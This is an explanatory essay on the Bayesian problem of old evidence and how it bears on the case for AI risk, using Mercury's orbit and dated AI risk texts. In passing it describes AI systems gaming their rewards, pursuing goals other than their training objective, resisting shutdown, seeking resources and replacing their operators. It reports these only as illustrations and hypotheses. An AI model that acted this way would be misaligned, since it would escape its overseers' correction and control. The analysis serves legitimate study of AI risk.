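# Old evidence in the case for AI risk: human evolution, gamed targets and early specification gaming

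## Why can evidence that is already known seem unable to confirm anything?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous often appeal to facts that people knew well before anybody made the arguments. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people do not pursue that as a goal. When managers judge a school or a hospital by a number, the staff often raise the number and neglect what it was meant to measure. Early AI programs met the literal terms of a task without doing what was intended. Philosophers of science use the term "old evidence" for facts that people already knew when they formulated or assessed a hypothesis. Taken at face value, Bayesian confirmation theory, a leading account of how evidence supports hypotheses, implies that a fact someone already knows for certain cannot raise the probability of anything. If that were right, these three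 kinds of fact could add nothing to the case for AI risk, and much of accepted science would lose its evidence too.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem

Bayesians treat probability as degree of belief. The philosopher Daniel Garber explains in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that a person's degree of belief in a statement measures how confident she is that it is true, and that it shows in her bets and other choices. The scale runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rational degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.7 to no rain breaks those laws, and she will accept a pair of bets that loses her money whether or not it rains.

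The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Under the standard Bayesian rule, called conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing else should set her new degree of belief in H equal to her old P(H|E). By the Bayesian definition, E confirms H for her if P(H|E) > P(H).

Confirmation is a rise in probability, so a confirmed hypothesis can still be improbable. In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023) distinguishes overall support, which is how probable a hypothesis is given all the evidence, from incremental support, which is confirmation in the sense used here.

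Bayes' theorem gives the size of the rise:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

A version in odds is easier to work with. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the theorem becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before learning E, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 confirms H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its odds unchanged. Philosophers have proposed several other measures of the strength of confirmation. Easwaran notes in *Bayesianism II* (2011) that these measures differ on how strong one case of confirmation is compared with another, but not on whether there is any confirmation at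 all.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Let H be the claim that a system shaped by optimisation for one objective often ends up pursuing something else. A researcher gives H a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. She is about to test a newly trained system, and E is the result that it pursues something other than its training objective. She thinks E has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. When she runs the test and observes E, her odds triple to 3 to 4. This raises the probability of H to about 0.43, so H is still more likely false than true.

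### Glymour's argument

The example works because the researcher did not know the result beforehand. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour worked out what happens to the calculation when the evidence is already known. His argument has three steps.

1. Scientists know E before anyone proposes H. When H appears, therefore, P(E) = 1.
2. If P(E) = 1, no probability is left over for cases in which E is false, so P(H and E) is the same as P(H). Dividing by P(H) gives P(E|H) = 1.
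3. With both values in Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).

The probability of H given E equals the probability of H, so by the definition above E does not confirm H. This argument holds whatever H and E are about.

The odds form gives the same result. P(E) is a weighted average of P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), and neither of those can exceed 1, so the average can reach 1 only if both do. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann 2019) gives this proof in a footnote. Since P(E) is 1 for old evidence, the likelihood ratio is always 1. If the researcher had heard the test result before she first thought of H, her 0.6 and 0.2 would both have been 1, and her odds would have stayed at 1 to 4. For the same reason, a fact she already knows for certain also cannot lower the probability of a hypothesis.

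This result is partly reasonable. Conditionalization describes a person who adjusts her beliefs each time she learns something. If she already had H in mind when she learned E, her present belief in H takes E into account, and counting E again would be a mistake. But if she thinks of H only after learning E, the rule gives her no way to take E into account, because it changes beliefs only when something new is learned.

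Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, denies that there is a real problem and holds that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. The three steps are valid as algebra, though, so a reply has to reject at least one of the assumptions behind them. One family of solutions rejects P(E) = 1 and uses the probabilities a person would have if she did not know E. The other keeps that value and attributes the confirmation to the discovery that H implies or explains E. Almost forty years after Glymour, Eva and Hartmann still found little consensus on which solution, if any, is right.

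### The orbit of Mercury

The history of science makes it hard to believe that old evidence never confirms a theory, although a Bayesian could in principle accept that conclusion. Glymour pointed out that Copernicus argued for his system from observations made over millennia, and that Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit has been the dominant example in the later literature.

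Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion (the point closest to the Sun) moves forward. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers observed somewhat more. Urbain Le Verrier identified the excess in 1859, and around 1890 Simon Newcomb recalculated it with better planetary masses and got a substantially higher figure. Both men had approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that the series converged. Glymour notes that the entire anomaly could therefore have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used a completely different method and got virtually the same value as Newcomb.

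By 1915, the observed motion of Mercury's perihelion differed from the Newtonian prediction by 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. On 18 November, Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, predicted an additional 43. Janssen and Renn (2021) report in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* that Einstein later said the result had given him heart palpitations, and that the mathematician David Hilbert, who was competing with him to find the field equations, congratulated him the day after the announcement.

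Einstein's success involved no new observation of Mercury, and he had known of the anomaly in its orbit for years. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein told a friend that he hoped to explain it. According to Glymour, other physicists still found the argument enormously forceful. He thinks it a fair conjecture that without it the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured the bending of starlight by the Sun. The philosopher John Worrall writes that all serious commentators regard Mercury's orbit as supporting the theory at least as strongly as any new prediction did.

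In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein remarked that classical mechanics could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only with improbable hypotheses devised for the purpose. In terms of likelihood ratios, the anomaly of 43 arcseconds per century was expected if general relativity was true and unlikely otherwise. But that comparison uses probabilities that no informed physicist had in 1915. Such a physicist already knew about the anomaly, so his probability for it was close to 1 on any theory he took seriously.

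Einstein later put less weight on the measurement. In a 1952 letter quoted by Janssen and Renn, he told the physicist Max Born that the gravitational equations would be convincing even without the perihelion result, the bending of light or the redshift. He thought the theory had little need of these tests, but that does not mean Mercury's orbit was no evidence for it.

### The moment of discovery and the years afterwards

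Garber noticed that Glymour's argument raises two different problems and called them historical and ahistorical. Later writers, including Sprenger (2015) in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, call them dynamic and static.

The dynamic problem is about a change of mind. An account of rational belief should be able to explain why Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose in November 1915, even though he had learned nothing new about Mercury. In June 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso had applied the same test to a preliminary version of the theory. After they traced an error in the mass of the Sun that had inflated their answer a hundredfold, the theory yielded only 18 of the missing seconds. Einstein kept quiet about the figure and went on working on the theory. He did not list the figure among his reasons for giving the theory up until November 1915. The astronomical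 fact was the same in both years, and he did not seriously doubt it in either.

The static problem concerns whether evidence still supports a theory long after everyone has taken it into account. A physicist who learned about general relativity and Mercury's orbit as a student does not become more confident of the theory when she reads about the orbit again. Yet it still seems correct for her to say that the orbit supports the theory, and to cite the orbit when someone proposes a rival.

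This second, static problem applies to all evidence that people have come to accept with certainty, whenever they found it. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whose classification Sprenger adopts, included evidence that scientists gathered after a theory was proposed and now take for granted. The 1919 eclipse measurements, for example, were new evidence at the time, but for anyone who is now certain of them, P(E) = 1 and, by Glymour's argument, they confirm nothing.

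Eells suggested reducing the static problem to the dynamic one by counting E as evidence for a theory if E confirmed the theory at some point in the past. Sprenger gives two reasons to doubt this. First, on most accounts of the dynamic problem, confidence rose because of the discovery that the theory accounts for E, so E itself never confirmed the theory. Second, the definition doesn't allow scientists to revise their view of how strong the evidence is.

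Both problems arise with AI risk. A reader who first meets the argument from human evolution may grow more worried about AI without learning anything new about evolution, which is the dynamic problem. If she has known the argument for ten years and wants to work out how much support the fact provides, she faces the static problem. A solution to one problem may not solve the other. Garber was willing to assume that imagining E unknown would solve the static problem, but he denied that it could explain the rise in Einstein's confidence, because Einstein already knew E when his confidence rose.

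### Does it help that nothing is ever quite certain?

The natural reply that P(E) is never exactly 1 removes very little of the problem, although van Fraassen remarked in *The problem of old evidence* (1988) that it would be the most effective response possible, since it would remove the problem altogether. On this reply, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, for example, might have been a measurement error.

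The reason is a limit on how far P(H) can rise. P(E|H) cannot be greater than 1, so by Bayes' theorem P(H|E) can be no greater than P(H) / P(E). Write P(E) as 1 − ε, where ε is the small doubt that remains about the evidence. Then:

P(H|E) − P(H) ≤ P(H) × ε / (1 − ε)

Suppose again, for illustration, that H starts at a probability of 0.2. If P(E) is 0.5, learning E could raise the probability of H to at most 0.4. The maximum is about 0.222 when P(E) is 0.9, 0.202 when it is 0.99, and 0.2002 when it is 0.999. The possible rise shrinks towards zero as P(E) approaches 1. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, derives a limit of ε / (1 − ε) for the measure of confirmation that Sprenger uses, and observes that the problem was always about the amount of confirmation. Physicists took Mercury's orbit to be strong support, whereas a gain in the fourth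 decimal place is very weak confirmation.

Glymour had anticipated a similar reply, that a theory does not entail the exact figure astronomers measured. He answered that the theory may well entail that the figure lies within a certain interval, and that this is what people believe anyway.

A more technical defence, proposed by David Christensen, measures confirmation by comparing P(H|E) with P(H|not-E) instead of with P(H). If H entails E, then P(H|not-E) is zero, and in the illustration with P(E) at 0.999 the difference is about 0.2, which looks like a reasonable degree of confirmation. But Sprenger points out that when P(E) is exactly 1, P(H|not-E) involves a division by zero and has no clear value. Even when P(E) is below 1, the score mostly reflects how far confidence in H would fall if E turned out to be false, whereas the rise in confidence in general relativity in 1915 did not come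 from rechecking the anomaly.

If the support a theory can draw from a fact depends on how much doubt remains about the fact, as the near-certainty reply holds, then, oddly, astronomers weaken the case for a theory by establishing more firmly the facts it explains. Doolittle's 1912 calculation, which removed the worry that the anomaly was a mathematical mistake, would have reduced the support Einstein could gain by explaining it three years later.

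## Which facts came before which AI risk arguments, and what do they bear on?

The order of facts and arguments is less clear in the case for AI risk than for Mercury, where the fact plainly came before the theory. Both the arguments and the facts about AI risk accumulated over many decades, so a fact can be older than one argument and newer than another.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins a timeline of AI risk arguments in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. By 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas grew gradually as they passed from person to person. Still, seven later texts have dates firm enough to compare with the dates of the facts.

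### When the arguments appeared

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed a version of it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960). He warned that anyone who starts a fast machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His evidence about real machines came mostly from checkers programs, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. These programs showed that a machine could outplay its designer, but none of them had pursued a wrong purpose. For that part of the warning, Wiener relied on tales in which magic grants wishes too literally, and on invented cases. In one, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock.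 In another, a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules wins on points by sacrificing national survival.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023). None of this depends on human evolution, gamed targets or misbehaving programs. Good had also published a version of the argument in 1959, before Wiener's article appeared.

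Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, but the draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). He wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite, and that AI has no actuarial statistics of the kind that exist for asteroid strikes. The lack of statistics helps explain why people who write about AI risk rely so heavily on facts from other subjects. Yudkowsky's chapter draws on biology. He wrote that natural selection builds complex machinery without a mind, and that researchers could cause a catastrophe by accumulating working algorithms in a similar way, without deeply understanding the result, and believing that it will be friendly.

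Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, put his paper on "basic AI drives" online on 30 November 2007 and presented it in Memphis on 3 March 2008. In the talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he argued from the economic theory of rational choice. He said a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist attempts to turn it off, since it plays no games while it is off, and would try to acquire resources, since they help with almost any goal. He used evolution only to argue that competition tends to weed out irrational behaviour.

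The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, though some of its arguments had appeared in his earlier papers. His best-known example is a system that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. He called this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system achieves what people asked for, but in an unexpected and harmful way.

The last two texts are technical papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016, discusses "reward hacking", where a system finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in June 2019, argues that training might produce a system whose own goals differ from its training objective. It uses humans, as products of natural selection, to illustrate the idea.

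### Old in relation to what?

The three kinds of fact have less exact dates. People limited the size of their families long before anyone knew about genes, but this became a fact about evolution only after Darwin. By 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher had written at length about wealthier people having fewer children. In 1964 William Hamilton gave the first mathematical definition of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's effect on relatives who share its genes. By 1956 there were enough reports of staff gaming their targets for V. F. Ridgway to survey them in a management journal. The "Goodhart effect" takes its name from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about statistical measures in 1975.

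The machine cases came later. In 1983 Douglas Lenat described a rule in his program Eurisko that gained credit for discoveries other rules had made. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit had produced a radio receiver that picked up a signal from nearby equipment. OpenAI's boat-race case, in which a program circled to collect points instead of finishing the course, dates from December 2016.

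Eurisko and the radio circuit came after Wiener's warning and before Bostrom's book, and the boat came after both. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells distinguishes such cases by whether people learned a fact before or after they formulated a theory.

If scientists learned E after they proposed T, as with the 1919 eclipse measurements, only the static problem arises. Eells calls this version "the problem of old new evidence". If they already knew E, he also asks whether they designed T to explain it. If so, he holds that E does not confirm T at all. Other philosophers disagree, but one can use his classification without accepting that claim.

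In the table, "later" means the fact became known after the argument was made. "Earlier" means the fact was known before the argument, and nothing in the text suggests the argument was designed to explain it. "Earlier, perhaps designed" means the fact was known before the argument and may have shaped it.

| Argument | Human goals and fitness (by 1930) | Gamed targets (by 1956) | Eurisko and the radio circuit (1983, 2002) | Boat race (December 2016) |
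|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | earlier | earlier | later | later |
| Good, 1965 | earlier | earlier | later | later |
| Yudkowsky, draft 2006, published 2008 | earlier, perhaps designed | earlier | earlier | later |
| Omohundro, paper 2007, talk 2008 | earlier | earlier | earlier | later |
| Bostrom, July 2014 | earlier | earlier | earlier | later |
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | earlier | earlier, perhaps designed | earlier, perhaps designed | later |
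| Hubinger and colleagues, June 2019 | earlier, perhaps designed | earlier | earlier | earlier |

It is easier to establish when a fact was known than whether a hypothesis was designed to fit it. Yudkowsky modelled a path to catastrophe on natural selection, and Hubinger and colleagues described human evolution in the same vocabulary as machine training, so in both cases the biology may have come before the hypothesis. Amodei and colleagues cited both Goodhart's law and the radio circuit when they introduced reward hacking. But an author can also reach a hypothesis on general grounds and look for illustrations afterwards, and readers can rarely tell from the finished text which happened. Bostrom, for instance, mentioned the radio circuit in his book, but he could have reached the idea of perverse instantiation from decision theory alone.

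The boat race is the clearest case in the table. Amodei co-wrote both the June paper on reward hacking and OpenAI's report on the boat six months later. For anyone who had read the paper before the report came out, the boat was ordinary new evidence.

Whether Eurisko is old evidence also depends on what counts as the same hypothesis. If Bostrom's perverse instantiation is the same idea as Wiener's warning, the hypothesis dates from 1960 at the latest, and Eurisko is a predictive success for it. If Bostrom's hypothesis is specifically about machines far more intelligent than people, it is newer than Eurisko, and Eurisko is old evidence for it.

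On Eells's account, whether a fact is part of the evidence for a theory depends on the history of one individual's beliefs. Someone who first heard of the radio circuit in Bostrom's book learned the fact and met the argument within a few pages. If she had some opinion about the hypothesis before she reached the example, Glymour's argument does not apply to her, because she was not yet certain of the fact at that point.

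This dependence on personal history has an awkward consequence, which Eells illustrates with made-up numbers. Suppose a theory T starts with a probability of 0.5. Its probability is 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given another fact F alone, and 0.8 given both. A person who learns E first raises her confidence in T to 0.7, so for her E is evidence for T. A person who learns F first raises his confidence to 0.9, then lowers it to 0.8 on learning E, so for him E is evidence against T. Once both people know E and F, they have the same confidence in T but disagree about what E contributed.

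Eells was not sure that this is a defect, but he passed on a remedy from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which is to go back to the starting probabilities and compare the probability of T given all the evidence with its probability given everything except E. In the example those are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against T for both people, whatever order they learned the facts in. Two people who heard about evolution and Eurisko in different orders can then agree about that evidence, provided that they started from the same probabilities.

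### Three claims that are easy to run together

A date settles how a fact could have been evidence for an argument, but not which of the argument's claims it supports. Three different claims are at issue:

- The proxy claim: strong optimisation of a measurable stand-in for a goal tends to produce high scores that miss the goal.
- The goal-divergence claim, or G: a system shaped by optimisation for one objective often ends up pursuing something else.
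- The catastrophe claim, or C: advanced AI built by methods like today's will probably cause human extinction or permanent loss of control.

The proxy claim describes failures in which the objective is flawed, and the system can fail this way while doing exactly what the objective rewards. Goal divergence can happen even when the designers choose the objective perfectly, because the system learns a different goal. Wiener's bottle factory and the boat race program, which did very well at scoring points, both illustrate the proxy claim. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with goal divergence.

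Human evolution bears on G. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about other things. Human evolution has less bearing on the proxy claim, since selection did not use a stand-in for fitness that people then learned to exploit. It is also narrow evidence. Ben Garfinkel calls the evolution of human intelligence and values "a single datapoint" that differs from the AI case in many important ways.

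Gamed targets bear on the proxy claim. They bear only weakly on G, because teachers and nurses did not get their goals from the target. Most of the early machine cases also bear on the proxy claim, and some may count slightly against G. For example, if the boat program was pursuing points, it was pursuing what its training rewarded.

None of these facts bears directly on C. AI has not caused an extinction, and a boat going round in circles is a far less serious failure. These facts can support C only through the proxy claim or G.

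### How support passes from goal divergence to catastrophe

How much gets through can be calculated. By the laws of probability, C is true either along with G or without it:

P(C) = P(C|G) × P(G) + P(C|not G) × [1 − P(G)]

Collecting the terms that contain P(G) gives

P(C) = P(C|not G) + [P(C|G) − P(C|not G)] × P(G)

Now suppose that a fact bears on C only through G. This means that once someone knows whether G is true, the fact makes no further difference to her confidence in C. Learning it changes P(G) and leaves the two conditional probabilities alone. Subtracting the old value of P(C) from the new one then gives

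change in P(C) = [P(C|G) − P(C|not G)] × change in P(G)

For illustration only, let P(C|G) be 0.3 and P(C|not G) be 0.05. If P(G) starts at 0.5, P(C) starts at 0.175. Suppose the human case has a likelihood ratio of 3 for G. The odds of G then rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and P(G) rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The difference between P(C|G) and P(C|not G) is 0.25, and so is the change in P(G), so P(C) rises by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, to about 0.24.

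The fact triples the odds of G but multiplies the odds of C by only about 1.5. Even if G became certain, P(C) could not rise above 0.3. The fact raises P(C) even less for someone who was already confident of G. If P(G) starts at 0.9, the same likelihood ratio raises it to about 0.96, and P(C) rises by less than 0.02.

The formula also applies to the proxy claim if that claim replaces G. But it doesn't justify adding the two results, because the claims may overlap in what they contribute to C.

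The assumption that a fact affects C only through G has to be checked for each fact. Human history, for example, also supports C by a different route, which Yudkowsky used. Humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and they came to dominate other species through intelligence. This shows what intelligence can do, whether or not humans want what selection favoured. It could raise P(C|G) itself, so the formula may not capture its effect if it is included under "human evolution".

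### What else the catastrophe claim needs

P(C|G) has to account for every other step between a system with the wrong goal and a catastrophe, including capability. A system with an unintended goal is only a nuisance if people can outwit it, so C requires machines that can overpower human opposition, whether they come from Good's intelligence explosion or slower progress. According to an extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. That doesn't refute his argument about what such a machine would do, since the argument didn't settle when one would be built.

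The unintended goal also has to lead to harm on a very large scale. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, establishes at most that a very capable system could have a terrible goal, not that it is likely to. Omohundro's argument is meant to fill part of this gap by showing that self-protection and resources are useful for almost any goal, including harmless-sounding ones. But it assumes that the system acts much like a rational agent with fixed preferences. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that, and that it is unclear whether very intelligent machines would.

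The argument also requires that people fail to stop the machine. Wiener worried that a machine might finish its work before anyone understood what it was doing. By 1970 Good was arguing that a plan to cut the power might not work, because the machine could influence who its operators were and later replace them with robots. Burden and colleagues also describe a more formal difficulty, which Nate Soares and colleagues found when they studied a system with a shutdown button. The system resists shutdown if it values it too little, and tries to make people press the button if it values it too much. Setting the value of shutdown equal to the value of continuing to run gives the system a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This shows that one simple remedy is hard to get right, but not that every remedy will fail.

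Finally, the outcome has to be extinction or a permanent loss of control, and bgarfinkel doubts that the second has a clear meaning. He argues that nobody chose the spread of farming, and that under strong competition no generation really chooses its future. In one more precise version he offers, even the most powerful people would have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. He adds that this could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended, for example because governments failed to coordinate. That is a reason not to set P(C|not G) at zero.

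These steps strongly affect how much the old facts should raise P(C). Suppose, again only as an illustration, that G leads to catastrophe if four further conditions hold, each with a probability of 0.72 given G and the conditions before it. The probability that all four hold is then about 0.27. If the probability of catastrophe by other routes is 0.05 when they do not all hold, P(C|G) is about 0.3, as before. For someone who gives each condition a probability of one half, P(C|G) is only about 0.11. Even if she agrees completely about human evolution and raises P(G) from 0.5 to 0.75 because of it, her P(C) rises by only about 0.015.

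## Can a known fact be weighed by imagining that it is not known?

In the calculations above, human evolution had a likelihood ratio of 3 for the goal-divergence claim. Glymour's argument implies that the ratio is 1 for anyone who is already certain of the fact. To get any other ratio, they have to use probabilities other than their current ones, and philosophers disagree about where those should come from.

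### Subtracting the fact

In the 1980s, the philosopher Colin Howson proposed weighing a known fact by the beliefs a person would have if she did not know it. As Sprenger explains, she removes E from her background knowledge and asks how much her odds on H would change if she learned E. On this view, to call E evidence for H is to describe a disposition, so E can be evidence for H even when her confidence in H is not rising, just as a dry sugar cube is soluble even when it is not dissolving. This answers the static problem directly, because she can do the exercise however long she has known E.

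The method works well for games of chance. In an example from Glymour, someone flips a coin three times and gets two heads and one tail. To judge whether the coin is fair, she uses the probability this result had before the flips, even though she now knows the result. That probability is 3/8, or 0.375, for a fair coin, and 27/64, or about 0.42, for a coin that lands heads three times out of four. The result favours the biased coin by a ratio of 1.125, however long she has known it.

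Howson defended subtraction for decades, including in *Scientific Reasoning*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Urbach, but he rejected it in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017). Mayo writes in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) that she was so surprised she wrote to him to check, and he confirmed that he had changed his view.

### Deriving the probability from the hypothesis

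Howson changed his mind because of what "degree of belief" means. Subjective Bayesians use P for how strongly a particular person believes something now, so someone who knows E but sets P(E) below 1 breaks the subjective Bayesian rules. Howson concluded that he had been using a different kind of probability, one that belongs to the older school of objective Bayesians.

For this school, P(E|H) is a relation between two statements, like logical implication but with degrees. It is 1 if H implies E, 0 if H implies that E is false, and somewhere in between otherwise. Only the statements to the right of the bar are taken as given, so it makes no difference who knows E. If a die is fair, the probability of a six is 1/6, both for someone about to roll it and for someone looking at the six. The statistician Harold Jeffreys called such values "direct probabilities".

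Howson's new view still requires deleting E from the background information, which also stands to the right of the bar. If E is left in, P(E|H) goes back to 1. For Mercury, Howson's background is the rest of what physicists knew about theory and experiment at the time. He can list this information and leave E out, without working out what Einstein would have believed without ever having heard of the anomaly.

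### Starting from no evidence at all

Another approach starts from hypothetical probabilities, which Meacham calls "ur-priors" in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. On one reading they are the degrees of belief a person should have if she had no evidence, and on another they represent her standards for judging evidence. Her degrees of belief at any time should equal her ur-priors conditional on the evidence she has then.

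To find out whether E supports H, she adds some background information B to her ur-priors and then checks whether E makes a difference:

E supports H, given B, if ur(H|B and E) > ur(H|B)

Under Howson's early proposal, a person subtracts the known fact from everything she believes, whereas with ur-priors she starts from nothing and adds what she needs. An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher shows that the results can differ. A writer knows that her books are popular and thinks popularity is a sign of importance, but she would not think this if her books were unpopular. When she imagines not knowing that they are popular, she also loses the opinion that popularity is a sign of importance, so subtraction implies that their popularity is no evidence of importance for her. Meacham considers this the wrong answer. Ur-priors avoid it because they hold her standards of evidence fixed while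 her information varies.

Huber objects in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?* that if a person's ur-priors, her first set of probabilities, can be anything the laws of probability permit, she can get almost any degree of confirmation she likes. Howson's later view limits this freedom for P(E|H) if H is definite enough to imply a probability for E, but it does much less to settle the prior probability of H.

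### Mercury in numbers

Let H be general relativity and E the observed excess in the motion of Mercury's perihelion, 45 ± 5 seconds of arc per century. Relativity's figure of 43 is within the margin of error, so Howson treats E as a consequence of H and sets P(E|H) at 1. Under classical theory there should have been no excess, and the observed excess was nine times the margin of error. Howson calls the probability of E on that theory extremely small but doesn't give a number.

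For illustration, let it be 0.001. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. Suppose a physicist in 1915 gave relativity prior odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 0.05. Her posterior odds are

1/20 × 1,000 = 50

or 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.98. One long-known fact has taken her from serious doubt to near certainty.

Now suppose that E was far less surprising on the classical theory, with a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 2, and her odds rise only from 1:20 to 1:10, a probability of about 0.09. E still confirms relativity, but she still thinks relativity is probably false. The table adds two colleagues with different priors. All the figures are illustrative.

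| Prior odds | Prior probability | Probability after a ratio of 1,000 | Probability after a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 200 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, all three physicists end up thinking relativity more likely true than false, while with a ratio of 2 they disagree nearly as much as before. A very large ratio makes an exact prior unnecessary, so Howson argues only that relativity's simplicity and the good opinion of experts kept its prior from being negligible.

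He does not think the prior can be dropped, and a version of one of his examples shows why. Someone tosses a coin 100 times and writes down the exact sequence of heads and tails. If the coin is fair, that sequence had a probability of about 1 in 10^30. The hypothesis that this sequence came up and that most of the moon is made of green cheese gives the sequence a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio favours it over the fair coin by about 10^30. Nobody should believe that hypothesis, because its prior probability is zero or nearly zero.

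### The trouble with deleting a belief

Deleting E alone may not remove it from someone's beliefs, because it may follow from the beliefs that remain. Sprenger credits the philosopher Charles Chihara with the objection that a person who reasons well also believes whatever follows from her beliefs. Suppose an astronomer believes that Mercury's orbit shows the anomaly and that Simon Newcomb calculated it correctly. She then also believes that either the anomaly is real or Newcomb made a mistake, since this follows from the first belief. If she deletes only her belief in the anomaly, she can derive it again from the other two. She has to give up one of those as well, and logic does not determine which.

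Huber states a formal rule that avoids this choice by defining the reduced background as the logically weakest statement that, together with E, implies the full background. That statement is "if E is true, then everything in my background is true", so the rule, taken literally, removes far too much. An astronomer who knew only that conditional would have no information about the masses of the planets, or anything else, in the case where the anomaly did not exist.

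Some beliefs depend on E without following from it. Astronomers made further calculations because they had found an anomaly, and Doolittle's, in 1912, confirmed it. If we imagine that the anomaly is not known, presumably we should also remove Doolittle's result and anything else that people learned while trying to explain the anomaly. Pregel points out that this requires either going back to the moment before the discovery or inventing a history of science in which it never happened. Going back to 1859 gives the beliefs of Le Verrier's contemporaries, which were nothing like Einstein's in 1915, and inventing an alternative history is practically impossible.

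Even choosing a date is difficult, because astronomers became confident in the anomaly over decades, not at a single moment. Glymour also imagines that someone had measured the bending of starlight around 1900. A later physicist judging how far this supported relativity would have to imagine not knowing the measurement. If she went back only as far as the nineteenth century and shared its theoretical assumptions, the bending would have seemed quite probable anyway, so the strength of the evidence would depend on which century she chose.

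In *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), Howson maintained that Chihara's objections "are easily dissolved", but by 2006 he and Urbach accepted that some evidence is too closely connected to the rest of a person's knowledge for her to separate it cleanly.

Eells adds that in some cases nobody would have formulated H without knowing E. It then makes little sense to ask how confident a scientist would have been in H if she had not known E, since she would never have thought of H. He also imagines someone whose knowledge of E once saved her life. Without that knowledge she would be dead and have no degrees of belief. *Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen 1999) describes cases in which a person who didn't believe E would also be thinking irrationally, so her imagined beliefs would be a poor guide to the evidence.

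These last objections count against Howson's first proposal, which depends on what a particular person would have believed. They have little force against his second, because Einstein's equations imply the same orbit however he came to write them down. Chihara's objection is harder to escape, because anyone who lists background information without E still has to decide which related facts to leave out.

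### Clear for dice, unclear for broad theories

Sprenger thinks scientists make the necessary judgments all the time. When they review a paper, they ask how probable the result would be if the theory were true and if it were false, even though they already know the result. He says the answers may be straightforward, or at least a matter of consensus. Pregel agrees about narrow statistical hypotheses, such as the claim that a die is loaded, but not about cases like Mercury's. Mayo similarly thinks one can subtract the data in formal statistics, where a model already assigns probabilities to every possible result, but not in historical cases.

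General relativity implies a figure for the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but "general relativity is false" is not a theory and implies no figure. Howson therefore replaces it with classical theory, on the grounds that this was the only alternative anyone took seriously at the time. Glymour had already criticised this kind of substitution. The probability of the evidence, E, is a sum over all the available theories, plus a term for the possibility that none of them is true. If someone admits that possibility but leaves out the term, their probabilities violate the laws of probability.

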